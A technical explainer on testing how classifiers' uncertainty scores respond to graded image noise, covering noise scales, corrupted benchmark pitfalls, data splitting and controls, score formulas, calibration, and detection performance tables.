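The noise parameter σ is exact and easy to reproduce. Using it as the scale for shift assumes that equal values of σ mean equal shifts, which is reasonable for one type of noise at one image size. However, σ can't be used to compare the severity of noise with that of fog.

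Signal distance measures how far the pixel values have moved, for example as the root-mean-square change r. Engineers often convert r to the peak signal-to-noise ratio, −20 log₁₀ r, which is 28 decibels for r = 0.04 and 20 for r = 0.10. Signal distance applies to every corruption that leaves the picture in place, but it gives equal weight to all pixel changes of the same size. Brightening a whole photograph by 0.1 gives the same r as adding Gaussian noise with σ = 0.1, although only the noise makes the picture grainy.

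Perceptual distances are meant to correct this by giving more weight to changes that people notice, but a classifier may not be sensitive to the same changes. In *Control+Shift*, Friedman and Chowers (2024) generated image sets with increasing shifts, and classifiers steadily lost accuracy even though the shifts were sometimes almost invisible to people. A perceptual distance would have been close to zero for those almost invisible shifts.

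Feature distance compares the clean and noisy images inside a neural network, where each layer turns the picture into a list of numbers. *Local Concept Embeddings for Analysis of Concept Distributions* computed vectors that represent a concept in such a layer and measured how similar they stayed when noise was added to the input. Similarity fell gradually as σ rose to 0.10, with the largest drop in the last layers and the smallest in the middle ones. The size of a shift therefore depends on the layer as well as the network. Spacing the noise levels evenly by distance in one layer can also favour detectors that use that layer, because they are likely to respond evenly.

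In *From Local Geometry to Global Pseudo-Labeling for Robust Positive-Unlabeled Learning*, Gabetni, Rocchi and colleagues (2026) take their features from the sixth block of a Vision Transformer because they found that this intermediate layer works well for covariate shift. They also describe total variation distance, which needs no network and is 0 when two distributions are identical and 1 when they do not overlap. With equal numbers of clean and shifted images, no detector can have an error rate below (1 − total variation)/2, so a distance of 0.2 means that at least 40% of decisions will be wrong. This would be an ideal scale for detection, but computing it requires the full distributions of clean and noisy photographs, which nobody has. Researchers can estimate it only for something simpler, such as a single score, and the result then describes only that score.

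The remaining option is to choose noise levels at which a fixed classifier loses, say, 2, 5, 10 and 20 percentage points of accuracy. This suits tests of harmful shift, because each step corresponds to a known loss of accuracy, and it allows comparisons between noise and fog. But the scale depends on the classifier used to set it. Hendrycks and Dietterich, who used AlexNet as their baseline, found that a ResNet-50 made 80% as many errors as AlexNet under Gaussian noise and 57% as many under changed brightness. If an experimenter adjusted both corruptions until AlexNet made equally many errors on each, the ResNet-50 would probably still make more errors on the noise. An accuracy scale also assigns zero to any noise that doesn't reduce the classifier's accuracy, so it is unsuitable when the detector should flag any change in the inputs.

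Researchers can avoid most of these difficulties by setting the steps by σ and reporting the root-mean-square change and the classifier's accuracy at each step. Readers can then convert the results to the scale they need and use the same images with another classifier in later studies.

### Generated shifts and hidden objects

Researchers can increase the noise added to existing photographs in fine steps, but noise represents few of the changes that occur in real photographs. Some therefore use image generators to produce other shifts on a continuous scale.

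Friedman and Chowers use a generator that turns a point in an abstract "latent" space into an image resembling those in CIFAR-10 or ImageNet. They define the intensity of a shift as the share of the shifted region that lies outside the training region. In one construction, the training images come from half of a sphere in the latent space, and the test images come from the same half-sphere after a rotation. A rotation of 45 degrees leaves three quarters of the new half-sphere inside the old one, so the intensity is 0.25. A rotation of 90 degrees gives an intensity of 0.5.

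To measure shift in the images themselves, they averaged the distance from each shifted image to its nearest neighbour in the training set. For many classifiers, accuracy fell roughly linearly as this distance grew. The overlap measure suits gradual changes in what photographs show, but it would not grade pixel noise well. Hardly any noisy photograph falls within the range of a clean collection, so the intensity would be close to 1 even for mild noise.

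In *CNS-Bench*, Dünkel, Jesslen and colleagues (2025) graded 14 changes of weather and style, including snow. They trained small sets of additional weights for Stable Diffusion, an image generator, and multiplied these weights by an adjustable number s. At s = 0 the generator produces the ordinary image, and a larger s adds more snow. They kept the object's shape largely the same by switching off the additional weights during the early steps of generation.

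Each image has a failure point, the smallest shift strength s at which a classifier gives the wrong class. The distribution of failure points shows whether a classifier deteriorates gradually or suddenly. The ranking of more than 40 classifiers changed with both the type and the strength of the shift. A detector could be tested the same way, using the smallest noise level σ that raises an alarm instead of the failure point.

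When the snowy test images are generated, the clean group should also consist of generated images, with s = 0. A ResNet-50 classified 68% of ordinary Stable Diffusion images correctly, and 74% after Dünkel and colleagues had adapted the generator to ImageNet, so the generator's images differ from ImageNet photographs even without snow. A detector that compares real clean photographs with generated snowy ones may therefore be detecting differences caused by the generator rather than the snow.

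A strong shift can also remove the object from the image. Dünkel and colleagues built a filter for such images that combines four similarity measures and rejects an image if at least two indicate a problem. On human-labelled images, it removed 88% of those that no longer showed the right class and 12% of the good ones. A simpler filter using only CLIP, a model that compares images with text, removed 90% of the bad images but also 36% of the good ones. Because the simpler filter discarded many difficult but valid images, it understated the drop in the classifier's accuracy.

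Pixel noise can have the same effect. *ConwayNet* continues its Gaussian levels past severity 5 up to σ = 1.20, where about two thirds of mid-grey values become pure black or white. Input changes are too easy to detect in such images. The images also make a test of error detection misleading, because the labelled object may no longer be visible and a "wrong" prediction then means little. Experimenters can show people sample images from the strongest levels and drop any level at which people cannot name the object.

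### Resizing and compression

The clean and noisy images should differ only in their noise, but the released ImageNet-C files do not guarantee this. Hendrycks and Dietterich saved them as lightly compressed JPEGs, and they point out that images with Gaussian noise therefore also have slight compression damage. Ordinary ImageNet photographs are JPEGs too, but testers usually shrink them after opening the files, which blurs the traces of compression. The ImageNet-C images were compressed again at their final size of 224 pixels. JPEG compression works on blocks of 8 × 8 pixels and can leave faint edges between them, so a detector that examines pixels might use these edges to separate clean images from noisy ones.

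The remedy is to shrink and crop the clean images in the same way as the noisy ones, save them at the same JPEG quality and load them again. The alternative is to compute the noise afresh from clean images and skip compression for both groups. In the ImageNet-C release notes, reproduced by Ecosyste.ms, the creators strongly prefer their JPEG files to noise computed in memory, because every study then uses identical images. That makes sense for comparing classifiers between papers, but in a detection test, matching the clean and noisy groups is more important. An experimenter can still make the test repeatable by saving the generated images and the random seed.

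The order of resizing and adding noise also affects the noise level. If noise is added first and the image's width and height are then halved, each new pixel averages four old ones, and σ falls from 0.08 to 0.04. The code in a tutorial for TorchUncertainty, another software library, resizes the image to 256 pixels, applies the corruption and then crops the result to 224. Cropping does not average pixels, so the noise keeps its strength. The tutorial's levels run from 0 to 5, where 0 is the uncorrupted image, so that image is resized and cropped in the same way as the others.

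CIFAR-10-C avoids the JPEG problem because it comes as plain arrays of pixel values. According to *CIFAR-10-C and CIFAR-10-P* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019), the first 10,000 images in each file have severity 1 and the last 10,000 have severity 5. The files don't include clean images (severity 0), so the tester has to take those from CIFAR-10.

### Dividing the photographs

In window detection, the clean and noisy groups in a two-sample test should contain different photographs. The test assumes that the groups are independent and allows for chance differences in content, such as one group having harder pictures. If both groups contain the same photographs, these differences cancel, and the test's calculation no longer fits the data.

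Suppose each group has 100 images and a test compares the groups' average uncertainty at a nominal false-alarm rate of 5%. Suppose also that a photograph's clean and noisy scores have a correlation of 0.9. The table gives the probability of an alarm.

| Rise in the average score | Different photographs | Same photographs |
|---|---|---|
| None (clean images) | 5% | 0% |
| 0.2 standard deviations | 29% | 4% |
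| 0.4 standard deviations | 81% | 99.7% |

Using the same photographs in the clean and noisy sets makes the detector look worse than it is for mild noise and better than it is for stronger noise. It also hides every false alarm. The effect on a single-image AUROC is much smaller, because that measure compares each noisy image with every clean one. With 10,000 photographs, only one comparison in 10,000 involves two versions of the same photograph.

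Rabanser and colleagues split their photographs at random, altered only the test group and compared it with a separate validation group. They repeated this with five random splits. A tester can do the same with CIFAR-10-C by choosing 5,000 of the 10,000 photographs as the clean reference set and taking noisy images only from the other 5,000. The clean originals of that second half serve as severity 0.

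The reference set should not contain the classifier's training images. In the study by Guérin and colleagues, the ResNet-34's error rate was about 25 times as high on clean test images as on its training images. Uncertainty is likely to be higher on new images too, so a detector that uses training images as its reference could raise an alarm even when the new images are clean.

The official training and test sets of a data set can differ even when nobody has altered the images. Rabanser and colleagues detected a shift between the original training and test sets of MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. The sixes in the training set leaned slightly to the right, while those in the test set were more open and centred. This difference did not harm the classifier, but in a noise experiment it would have increased the apparent power of the shift tests at every severity. Pooling all the images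 and splitting them again at random removes the difference.

### The severity-0 control

A severity-0 control runs clean images through the whole procedure with σ = 0, so the detector should raise alarms at its nominal rate. If that rate is 5%, 200 independent clean windows should produce about ten alarms, and any count from 4 to 16 is compatible with it. A much higher count means that the clean images differ from the reference set in some way other than added noise.

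One of the methods Pullu and colleagues tested compared the retailer's data one column at a time, and it raised an alarm in every window, whether or not the window contained drift. If the study had not included windows without drift as a control, the method would have seemed perfect. The false alarms arose because some columns resembled identification numbers, and the researchers had taken the reference rows and the current rows from different positions in their tables instead of at random. These columns therefore differed even when there was no drift.

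A severity-0 control misses faults that appear only together with the shift. Pullu and colleagues also used five families of artificial data in which the relation between inputs and labels changed, while the distribution of the inputs was meant to stay the same. Tests that examine single columns should not detect such a change, and several of them found nothing in four families. In the fifth, they detected a change every time because the program that generated the data had accidentally rescaled a column wherever the drift began. For image noise, a comparable check is to include a detector that should not respond to the noise, such as one that uses only image width and height. If this detector raises more alarms as σ increases, the test set has a fault.

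The clean windows used to set a threshold should be separate from those used to measure its false-alarm rate. Pullu and colleagues set the threshold for their best method from 29 clean windows, aiming for a level that only 1% of clean windows would exceed. They acknowledge that 29 windows cannot guarantee a 1% rate and that a single outlier largely determined the threshold. They also included the same 29 windows when calculating their reported false-alarm rate of 3.2%, so that rate is not a fully independent test of the threshold.

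## Computing uncertainty scores and tracing them as noise grows

An experimenter runs the clean and noisy images through the classifier and records an uncertainty score for each one. Plotting the scores against noise strength gives the response curve. Its shape depends on the formula for the score, the network, and the noise. Most curves rise at first, but some flatten or turn down under strong noise, and the noisiest images can then score almost as low as clean ones.

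### Formulas for five scores

A classifier's last layer outputs one number, called a logit, for each class. If the logits for K classes are z₁ to z_K, the softmax probabilities are pₖ = exp(zₖ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ). The table gives five common uncertainty scores.

| Score | Formula | Range |
|---|---|---|
| One minus the maximum | 1 − maxₖ pₖ | 0 to 1 − 1/K |
| Entropy | H(p) = −Σₖ pₖ ln pₖ | 0 to ln K |
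| Energy | −ln Σₖ exp(zₖ) | unlimited |
| Mutual information | H(p̄) − average of H(p) over M predictions | 0 to ln M or ln K, whichever is smaller |
| Dirichlet uncertainty | K / Σₖ (eₖ + 1) | 0 to 1 |

One minus the maximum probability uses only the top class's probability, while entropy also depends on how the other classes share the remainder. If a ten-class model assigns 0.55 to "frog", the first score is 0.45 regardless of how the rest is divided. The entropy is 0.69 nats (the unit for natural logarithms) if "truck" gets the whole remainder, but 1.68 nats if the other nine classes share it equally.

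Energy also depends on the overall level of the logits, which has no effect on the softmax probabilities. The logits (5, 2, 1) and (8, 5, 4) give identical probabilities, but their energies are −5.07 and −8.07. If noise lowers all the logits by the same amount, energy rises but the probabilities stay the same.

Mutual information requires several predictions for the same image. They can come from an ensemble of separately trained networks or from dropout, which switches off a random part of a single network on each pass. In the formula, p̄ is the average of the M sets of probabilities. Its entropy is high if the individual predictions are uncertain or if confident predictions disagree. Subtracting the average entropy of the individual predictions leaves the part that comes from disagreement.

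Dirichlet uncertainty comes from evidential networks, which output a non-negative amount of evidence eₖ for each class instead of logits. The values eₖ + 1 define a Dirichlet distribution, which describes how plausible each possible set of class probabilities is. With no evidence, every set is equally plausible and the uncertainty score is 1. The score falls as the total evidence grows, regardless of which classes the evidence supports.

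### One photograph at four noise levels

Suppose a classifier with three classes, "frog", "ship" and "truck", receives the same photograph of a frog at four noise levels. The logit for "frog" is listed first.

| Noise | Logits | One minus the maximum | Entropy | Energy | Dirichlet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | (8, 2, 1) | 0.003 | 0.02 | −8.00 | 0.21 |
| Mild | (5, 2, 1) | 0.064 | 0.27 | −5.07 | 0.27 |
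| Medium | (2.5, 2, 1) | 0.453 | 0.95 | −3.10 | 0.35 |
| Strong | (1, 6, 1) | 0.013 | 0.08 | −6.01 | 0.27 |

Under mild noise, the logits are 5, 2 and 1. Their exponentials are 148.4, 7.4 and 2.7, which add up to 158.5. Dividing by this sum gives probabilities of 0.936, 0.047 and 0.017, so one minus the maximum is 0.064. The entropy is 0.06 + 0.14 + 0.07 = 0.27 nats, and the energy is −ln 158.5 = −5.07. The Dirichlet column uses the logits as evidence and adds one to each, which gives a score of 3 / (6 + 3 + 2) = 0.27. This score is only for illustration, since an evidential network has its own training loss and would produce different numbers.

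All four scores rise as noise increases to medium. Under strong noise, the classifier labels the frog a ship with a probability of 0.987, and all four scores fall. If the alarm threshold for one minus the maximum probability is 0.25, only the medium-noise image raises an alarm. The strong-noise image, the only one the classifier mislabels, scores lower than the mild-noise image.

The example also shows that softmax can make one minus the maximum look flat at low severities while the logits are already changing. Between no noise and mild noise, the top logit falls by 3 and energy rises by 2.9, but one minus the maximum rises by only 0.06. It rises by 0.39 between mild and medium noise, where the top logit falls by 2.5 and energy rises by 2.0. Energy does not necessarily detect mild noise better, though, because its values may also vary more among clean images.

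Mutual information needs at least two predictions. The next table compares two networks that share the same doubt with two that confidently disagree.

| Logits of network A | Logits of network B | One minus the maximum, averaged prediction | Entropy, averaged prediction | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2.5, 2, 1) | (2.5, 2, 1) | 0.45 | 0.95 | 0 |
| (5, 2, 1) | (2, 5, 1) | 0.51 | 0.77 | 0.49 |

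The shared doubt has higher entropy, but the disagreement has higher mutual information. If both networks produced (1, 6, 1), the mutual information would again be zero even if that prediction were wrong, so an ensemble can reveal a confident error only if its members don't all make the same one.

### Why uncertainty usually rises

*Understanding Softmax Confidence and Uncertainty* (Pearce, Brintrup and Zhu, 2021) explains why unfamiliar images tend to produce lower confidence. The last layer computes a logit for each class k by taking the dot product of the image's feature vector, h, and the class's weight vector, wₖ. Ignoring the constant bias term, the logit is |wₖ| |h| cos θₖ, where |h| is the length of the feature vector and θₖ is the angle between the two vectors. The top logit can therefore fall because the features are weaker or because they point in an unfamiliar direction.

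A filter in an image network produces a large output when part of the image matches the filter's pattern. Unfamiliar images contain fewer of the patterns that distinguish the training classes, so their features tend to be weaker. Noise can have the same effect by breaking up edges and textures. If the features shrink to half their length, the logits (8, 2, 1) become (4, 1, 0.5), and one minus the maximum softmax probability rises from 0.003 to 0.074. The score is 0.284 at a quarter of the original length and reaches its limit of 0.667 at zero.

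A change of direction lowers confidence reliably only if the class weights are well arranged. Pearce and colleagues proved this for weights with equal lengths and evenly spread directions, and they found that trained networks come reasonably close to this arrangement. They also fixed the class weights of a small digit classifier in several arrangements and trained the rest of the network. Every version reached about 99.5% accuracy, but only those with evenly spread or trainable class weights were good at telling digits from pictures of clothing. Two classifiers with the same clean accuracy can thus have very different response curves.

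If the features keep shrinking, only the biases remain, and every image gets the same output. Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, found that this output is often close to the best constant guess, the single prediction that would minimise average training loss if the network ignored the image. For an ordinary classifier, this guess assigns each class a probability equal to its share of the training labels. On CIFAR-10 that is 10% per class, so one minus the maximum probability moves towards 0.9 and entropy towards ln 10, or 2.30 nats.

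They tested this on CIFAR-10-C with five training runs of a classifier. To measure how far each corrupted set had shifted, they trained a simple second classifier to tell it from the training images, using features from a separate network. The second classifier's average probability for the correct answer is 0.5 if the two sets look alike and 1 if they are perfectly distinguishable. They then calculated how far the first classifier's predictions were from the constant guess, using the average Kullback–Leibler divergence from the predictions to that guess. When all classes are equally common, this divergence equals ln K − H(p), so on CIFAR-10 a prediction moves closer to the constant guess when its entropy rises.

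The predictions moved closer to the constant guess as the corrupted images became easier to distinguish from the training images. Kang and colleagues found the same trend across eight datasets, including sketches of ImageNet objects and written product reviews. They also tested models that predict a mean and a standard deviation, and the predicted standard deviation rose on shifted inputs. It would have fallen if shifted inputs merely made every output smaller.

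Measurements inside the networks support the explanation. In the later layers of a CIFAR-10 classifier, the signal weakened as the noise increased, and it weakened more with each layer. A smaller share of the features lay in the directions to which the next layer's weights respond most strongly. When the features at a late layer were set to zero, the biases alone produced an output close to the constant guess. The pattern held with and without normalisation layers, which rescale the signal.

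The mathematical support covers only a simplified deep network with two classes. It shows that the network's output becomes small if the features leave a narrow set of directions. The researchers only hypothesise that the features of unfamiliar inputs tend to leave those directions.

### When the drift towards a constant guess fails

One of the two exceptions Kang and colleagues report is an adversarial attack on a digit classifier. The attacked images were further from the training data than clean ones, but their features were stronger and the predictions moved away from the constant guess. This is unsurprising, because adversarial pixel changes, unlike random noise, are chosen for their effect on the network.

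The other exception involves ordinary noise. When the researchers blurred photographs of faces, a model that estimates people's ages drifted towards its constant guess. Under impulse noise, its features grew stronger and its age estimates rose, moving away from the constant guess. The researchers suspect that the model had learned to use uneven texture as a sign of wrinkles. Noise that resembles something a network uses as evidence may therefore increase the network's confidence. A classifier of fabrics or road surfaces might have the same problem.

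The balance of classes in the training labels also affects the score. Suppose a factory trains a classifier on photographs of parts, of which 95% are intact and 5% cracked. The best constant guess is then a 0.95 probability of "intact", and one minus the maximum probability drifts towards 0.05 as the noise grows. This drift is expected, but it doesn't produce an alarm because many clean photographs of doubtful parts would score higher. CIFAR-10 and ImageNet have balanced or nearly balanced classes, so tests on them do not expose this weakness.

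The constant guess also depends on the training loss, and Kang and colleagues made use of this. They trained a CIFAR-10 model to predict the reward for each action, with +1 for naming the right class, −4 for naming a wrong one and 0 for abstaining. Naming the same class for every image gives an average reward of 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × (−4) = −3.5, so abstaining is the best constant choice. The model abstained more often as the shift increased. A standard classifier in the same test almost never abstained, because its training never included abstaining as a correct answer.

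These results are averages and don't show how soon a single image's score will change. Pearce and colleagues found that softmax confidence failed to flag unfamiliar images mainly because their last-layer features overlapped with those of training images. Mild noise may hardly change these features, so it is likely to be missed for the same reason. Kang and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot yet say exactly when the drift will occur or how strong it will be.

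### Calibration under corruption

Uncertainty can rise with noise but too slowly to match the drop in accuracy. A classifier is well calibrated if its probabilities match its accuracy, so that it is right on 70% of the images to which it assigns a top probability of 0.7. The usual measure of miscalibration is the expected calibration error. With images grouped into buckets by top probability, it is the average gap between each bucket's accuracy and its average top probability, weighted by the number of images in the bucket. Suppose one bucket has 60 images with an average top probability of 0.95 and an accuracy of 0.90, and another has 40 images with an average top probability of 0.60 and an accuracy of 0.50. The expected calibration error is 0.6 × 0.05 + 0.4 × 0.10 = 0.07.

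The best-known study of calibration under graded corruption is by Ovadia and colleagues (2019). They tested a ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10 and a ResNet-50 on ImageNet, applying their 16 corruptions to the test images. They compared the plain networks with several remedies, three of which appear in the table. Temperature scaling divides all logits by one number, T, chosen on clean validation images. Dropout averages the predictions from 128 random passes, and the ensemble averages those of ten networks. The quartiles are of calibration error across the corrupted test sets.

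| Method | CIFAR-10, lower quartile | CIFAR-10, median | CIFAR-10, upper quartile | ImageNet, upper quartile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain network | 0.057 | 0.127 | 0.288 | 0.164 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.022 | 0.049 | 0.180 | 0.129 |
| Dropout | 0.021 | 0.034 | 0.174 | 0.109 |
| Ensemble | 0.031 | 0.037 | 0.110 | 0.053 |

Calibration error increased with the strength of the corruption for every method, probably because accuracy fell faster than confidence. The measure ignores the direction of the gap, so a large value could also mean too little confidence. Temperature scaling reduced the error, though, and it probably did so by making the plain network's predictions less confident, since it gave the highest entropy of all the methods on unfamiliar images.

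On CIFAR-10, temperature scaling has a lower error than the ensemble at the lower quartile but a much higher one at the upper quartile. The temperature T is chosen on clean images and cannot adapt to noise that appears later. Plain networks with twice as many filters were no better calibrated under medium and strong corruption, so the ensemble's advantage does not come simply from its size. Five networks gave most of the benefit of a larger ensemble.

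If a classifier is poorly calibrated, its average confidence is an unreliable estimate of its accuracy. Suppose noise lowers accuracy from 94% to 80% but the average top probability only from 0.95 to 0.91. An operator who tolerates accuracy losses of up to five percentage points would infer a loss of four points and miss a harmful shift that lowered accuracy by 14 points.

Calibration matters less for detecting noise, because a detector compares scores with those of clean images and doesn't need them to be accurate probabilities. Temperature scaling with T = 2 changes the four values of one minus the maximum probability in the frog example from 0.003, 0.064, 0.453 and 0.013 to 0.074, 0.264, 0.556 and 0.141. They all rise but stay in the same order, so a threshold adjusted to the new clean scores would work no better than before. Temperature scaling can reorder images when there are more than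 two classes, but it does not make a confidently wrong prediction look doubtful. A classifier that always predicted the class proportions would be perfectly calibrated on balanced test data, but its constant score could not detect noise.

Recent results also show that calibration and detection are only loosely connected. In *Stochastic Nonlinearities Improve Uncertainty Estimation*, Sarhangzadeh, Shebly and Oner (2026) trained CIFAR-10 classifiers with several uncertainty methods. They measured calibration on clean images and tested how well each method distinguished these images from SVHN house numbers.

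| Method | Accuracy | Calibration error, clean images | AUROC against house numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dropout, five passes | 93.5% | 0.011 | 84.2% |
| Averaging over altered copies of the image | 94.2% | 0.011 | 93.6% |
| Ensemble of five networks | 94.9% | 0.009 | 91.9% |
| Laplace approximation | 93.8% | 0.090 | 92.6% |
| Random switching of activation functions | 94.6% | 0.009 | 95.1% |

The table shows that low calibration error on clean images is a poor reason to choose a detector. The Laplace approximation, which estimates a range of plausible weights around those of a trained network, has by far the worst calibration but a higher AUROC than the ensemble. Dropout and averaging over altered copies are equally well calibrated, but their AUROCs differ by more than nine points. House numbers are new classes, so these figures can't be used to predict how the methods would rank on noisy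 images of known classes such as frogs.

The last row shows the new method. On each pass, every unit of the network randomly uses one of two activation functions, which compute the unit's output from its input. The uncertainty score is the variance of the class probabilities across passes, a measure of how much the passes disagree. Methods that use several passes require more computation than a single pass. In a separate test, five passes reduced the calibration error from 0.026 to 0.009 and raised the running time from 3.1 to 11.1 seconds.

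### Scores that fall under strong noise

Like the classifier in the frog example, real classifiers can be confidently wrong. Geirhos, Medina Temme and colleagues (2018), in *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks*, tested three ImageNet classifiers, GoogLeNet, VGG-19 and ResNet-152, on distorted photographs. Average entropy generally rose with distortion in every experiment. But under uniform noise, and under a distortion that scrambles the shapes in the picture, all three networks became more certain again at some higher distortion levels. ResNet-152 also did so under strong blur, and it was consistently more confident than the other two.

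Their uniform noise adds a random number between −w and w to each pixel, which gives it a standard deviation of w/√3. They first reduced the photographs to 30% of their normal contrast, which made the noise about three times as strong relative to the picture as it would be at full contrast. Adjusted for contrast, w = 0.2 corresponds to σ = 0.38, the strongest Gaussian noise in ImageNet-C (severity 5), and their scale continued to w = 0.9. A test that stops at severity 5 could therefore miss a downturn that begins just beyond it.

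The networks put most of the distorted images into a few classes. ResNet-152 labelled almost every photograph with strong uniform noise a bottle, and chose "dog" or "bird" when another distortion had scrambled the image's spatial frequencies. This resembles the drift that Kang and colleagues describe, where the output depends less and less on the image, but the networks drifted towards a confident answer rather than the cautious class shares. An operator who counted the predicted classes in each window would still get a clear warning from the excess of "bottle" labels, even though every prediction looked certain.

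Training on noisy images helps only with familiar noise. When Geirhos and colleagues trained networks on the test distortions, the networks' answers stayed spread over the test's 16 categories, even where accuracy was low. Networks trained on every distortion except one type of noise classified only 11 to 14% of images with that noise correctly, compared with about 6% for random guessing. An operator who adds one kind of noise to the training data should therefore trace the response curve again for other kinds.

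In *Efficient Post-Hoc Uncertainty Calibration via Variance-Based Smoothing*, Denoodt and Oramas (2025) trained small image networks on CIFAR-10 from ten random starting points and added noise in steps. The entropy of the plain and temperature-scaled networks rose at low noise levels, but at high levels both became too confident in wrong answers. Dropout did not solve the problem. Its entropy fell at high noise levels and varied between training runs, some of which were more confident on noisy images than on clean ones. A single training run could therefore give a misleading response curve.

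Their remedy measures how much the logits vary across the image. The network produces logits for 64 overlapping regions before combining them into one prediction, and the method divides the combined logits by a number that grows with the variation between regions. If that number is 4, the logits (1, 6, 1) become (0.25, 1.5, 0.25), and one minus the maximum softmax probability rises from 0.013 to 0.36. The number is never below 1, so the method cannot make a prediction more confident. It also leaves the predicted class unchanged.

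On CIFAR-10, this method gave better entropy curves than dropout for Gaussian noise and one kind of distortion. It needed about as much memory as the plain network (0.35 gigabytes), while dropout with ten parallel passes needed 4.04 gigabytes. But under geometric transformations of the whole image, the variation between regions fell as the images got worse. The method works only if the corruption makes different parts of the image lead to different answers.

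An ensemble's entropy can also flatten out because the number of networks limits it. If each of M networks is completely certain, the entropy of their average cannot exceed ln M, which it reaches when every network chooses a different class. For ten networks the limit is 2.30 nats, far below the maximum of 6.91 for the 1,000 classes of ImageNet. Denoodt and Oramas saw this plateau with ten networks that identified 251 speakers from recordings. As the noise increased, the ensemble's divergence from a uniform distribution stopped falling at about 3.5. Subtracting that from 5.53 nats, the maximum entropy for 251 classes, gives an entropy of about 2.0, which is so close to the limit for ten confident networks that more noise could hardly have raised it.

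### Vision-language models

Vision-language models answer written questions about images, and they can be treated as classifiers if each question comes with a fixed list of answers. In *Diagnosing Corruption-Induced Reliability Failures in Vision-Language Models*, Sui, Li and colleagues (2025, revised 2026) had 13 such models answer 849 multiple-choice questions about clean images and about the same images with 19 types of corruption at five severities. For each question, applying softmax to the logits of the K answer options gives a probability distribution. Dividing the entropy of this distribution by ln K puts questions with different numbers of options on the same scale from 0 to 1.

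On average, corruption made the models less certain, but only slightly. Weighting their group averages by size gives a rise of about 0.03 on the scale from 0 to 1. The small average conceals large changes in both directions:

| Change from clean to corrupted image | Share of pairs | Average change in entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Less certain, confidence fits correctness worse | 28.4% | +0.138 |
| Less certain, confidence fits correctness better | 23.7% | +0.134 |
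| More certain, confidence fits correctness worse | 22.6% | −0.124 |
| More certain, confidence fits correctness better | 13.4% | −0.095 |
| On the border between these groups | 12.0% | 0.000 |

In about 36% of the pairs, corruption made the model more certain, so an entropy detector would be less likely to flag the corrupted image than the clean one. The 22.6% in which the fit also got worse are the most troubling, because the model typically gives a wrong answer more confidently than before.

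When answers changed from correct to wrong and stayed wrong as severity increased, most models became less certain on average, but Gemma 3 became more certain. One model's response curve is therefore weak evidence of how another model will respond.

The researchers chose questions whose answers tended to change under corruption, so the shares are probably higher than in ordinary use. All 13 models date from 2025 or earlier.

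Some commercial models don't reveal their logits. Sui and colleagues suggest asking such a model the same question many times with some randomness and using the frequency of each answer as its probability. For one model that also provided logits, this method and the logits gave almost the same value on the paper's summary measure of reliability. Detecting small changes takes many repeats. With 20 repeats, a model with the clean frog's true probabilities from the earlier example would give the same answer every time in 93% of trials, and one with the mildly noisy frog's probabilities would do so in 27%.

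### What a rising curve guarantees

A response curve is monotone if the average score rises with every increase in noise. A monotone curve guarantees very little about single images, because the average can rise while fewer images exceed the alarm threshold. In the next table, ten images receive weaker and then stronger noise, and the threshold is 0.25.

| Noise | Scores of the ten images | Average score | Images that raise an alarm |
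|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker | six at 0.05, four at 0.30 | 0.15 | 4 |
| Stronger | eight at 0.05, two at 0.80 | 0.20 | 2 |

This problem doesn't arise if, at every threshold, the share of images scoring above it rises with the noise. Under this stronger form of monotonicity, power also rises at any fixed false-alarm rate. Experimenters can check for it by plotting the share of images above several thresholds as well as the average score. Power may still be low: for example, if noise raises the average score from 0.10 to 0.12, and clean and noisy scores are both normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.10, the AUROC is only 0.56.

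The average uncertainty score can also rise simply because the classifier makes more mistakes. Suppose correctly classified images average 0.10 and misclassified ones 0.40 at every noise level. If accuracy falls from 94% to 80%, the overall average rises from 0.118 to 0.160, although the average within each group is unchanged. Separate curves for correct and incorrect predictions show whether this is happening. Error detection also requires these curves to stay apart, which a rising overall average doesn't guarantee.

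A monotone curve also does not support conclusions about noise beyond the tested range, or about another corruption or network. Within that range, if the average score rises steadily with noise, an operator who already knows the type of noise can estimate its strength from the average over a large group of images. If the curve rises and then falls, the estimate is ambiguous because mild and strong noise can produce the same average.

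Detection can still work when the score falls. The strongly noisy frog scores 0.013, lower than at mild noise but above the clean score of 0.003, so a low enough threshold would catch it. If predictions become more confident on noisy images than on clean ones, as in some of the dropout runs, a detector that flags only high scores will fail. In window detection, a two-sided test, which raises an alarm when scores are unusually high or low, can still detect the change.

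## Why mild noise is hard to flag from a single image

An uncertainty score can rise steadily with noise and still not reliably show whether a single image is noisy. The table shows how well seven methods separate clean CIFAR-10 images from corrupted ones, according to *Possibilistic Predictive Uncertainty for Deep Learning*. Each figure is an AUPR in percent, averaged over the 19 CIFAR-10-C corruption types and five training runs.

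| Method | Severity 1 | Severity 2 | Severity 3 | Severity 4 | Severity 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 56.4 | 61.9 | 65.9 | 69.9 | 75.0 |
| EDL | 54.8 | 59.0 | 62.5 | 65.9 | 70.2 |
| I-EDL | 56.3 | 61.5 | 65.4 | 69.5 | 74.6 |
| R-EDL | 57.4 | 62.2 | 65.7 | 69.3 | 73.6 |
| DAEDL | 57.9 | 63.2 | 67.5 | 72.2 | 77.7 |
| F-EDL | 59.0 | 65.1 | 69.5 | 73.9 | 78.7 |
| DAPPr | 58.8 | 65.2 | 69.8 | 74.3 | 79.7 |

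Guessing would give 50% whichever group counts as positive, because each corruption has 10,000 images at each severity, as many as the clean test set. At severity 1, the softmax score is 6.4 points above chance and the best method is 9.0 points above. These averages cover 19 types of corruption, including blur, fog and changes of brightness, so they describe mild corruption in general and not Gaussian noise alone.

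### The methods behind the numbers

The softmax row comes from an ordinary classifier, and the other six methods use evidential networks, which output evidence for each class. The score is always one minus the largest class probability, so the methods differ only in how they train the network and compute the probabilities:

- EDL, the original method, adds one to the evidence for every class. Its training loss penalises wrong probabilities and evidence for wrong classes.
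- I-EDL gives the classes different weights during training, based on Fisher information, a statistical measure of how much an observation reveals about a parameter.
- R-EDL drops some of EDL's restrictions on training.
- DAEDL checks how common an image's features are among the training images and makes the class probabilities more equal if they are rare.
- F-EDL replaces the Dirichlet distribution with a more flexible one.
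- DAPPr uses possibility theory, which rates the plausibility of each prediction on a scale with a maximum of one, instead of dividing a total probability of one among all predictions.

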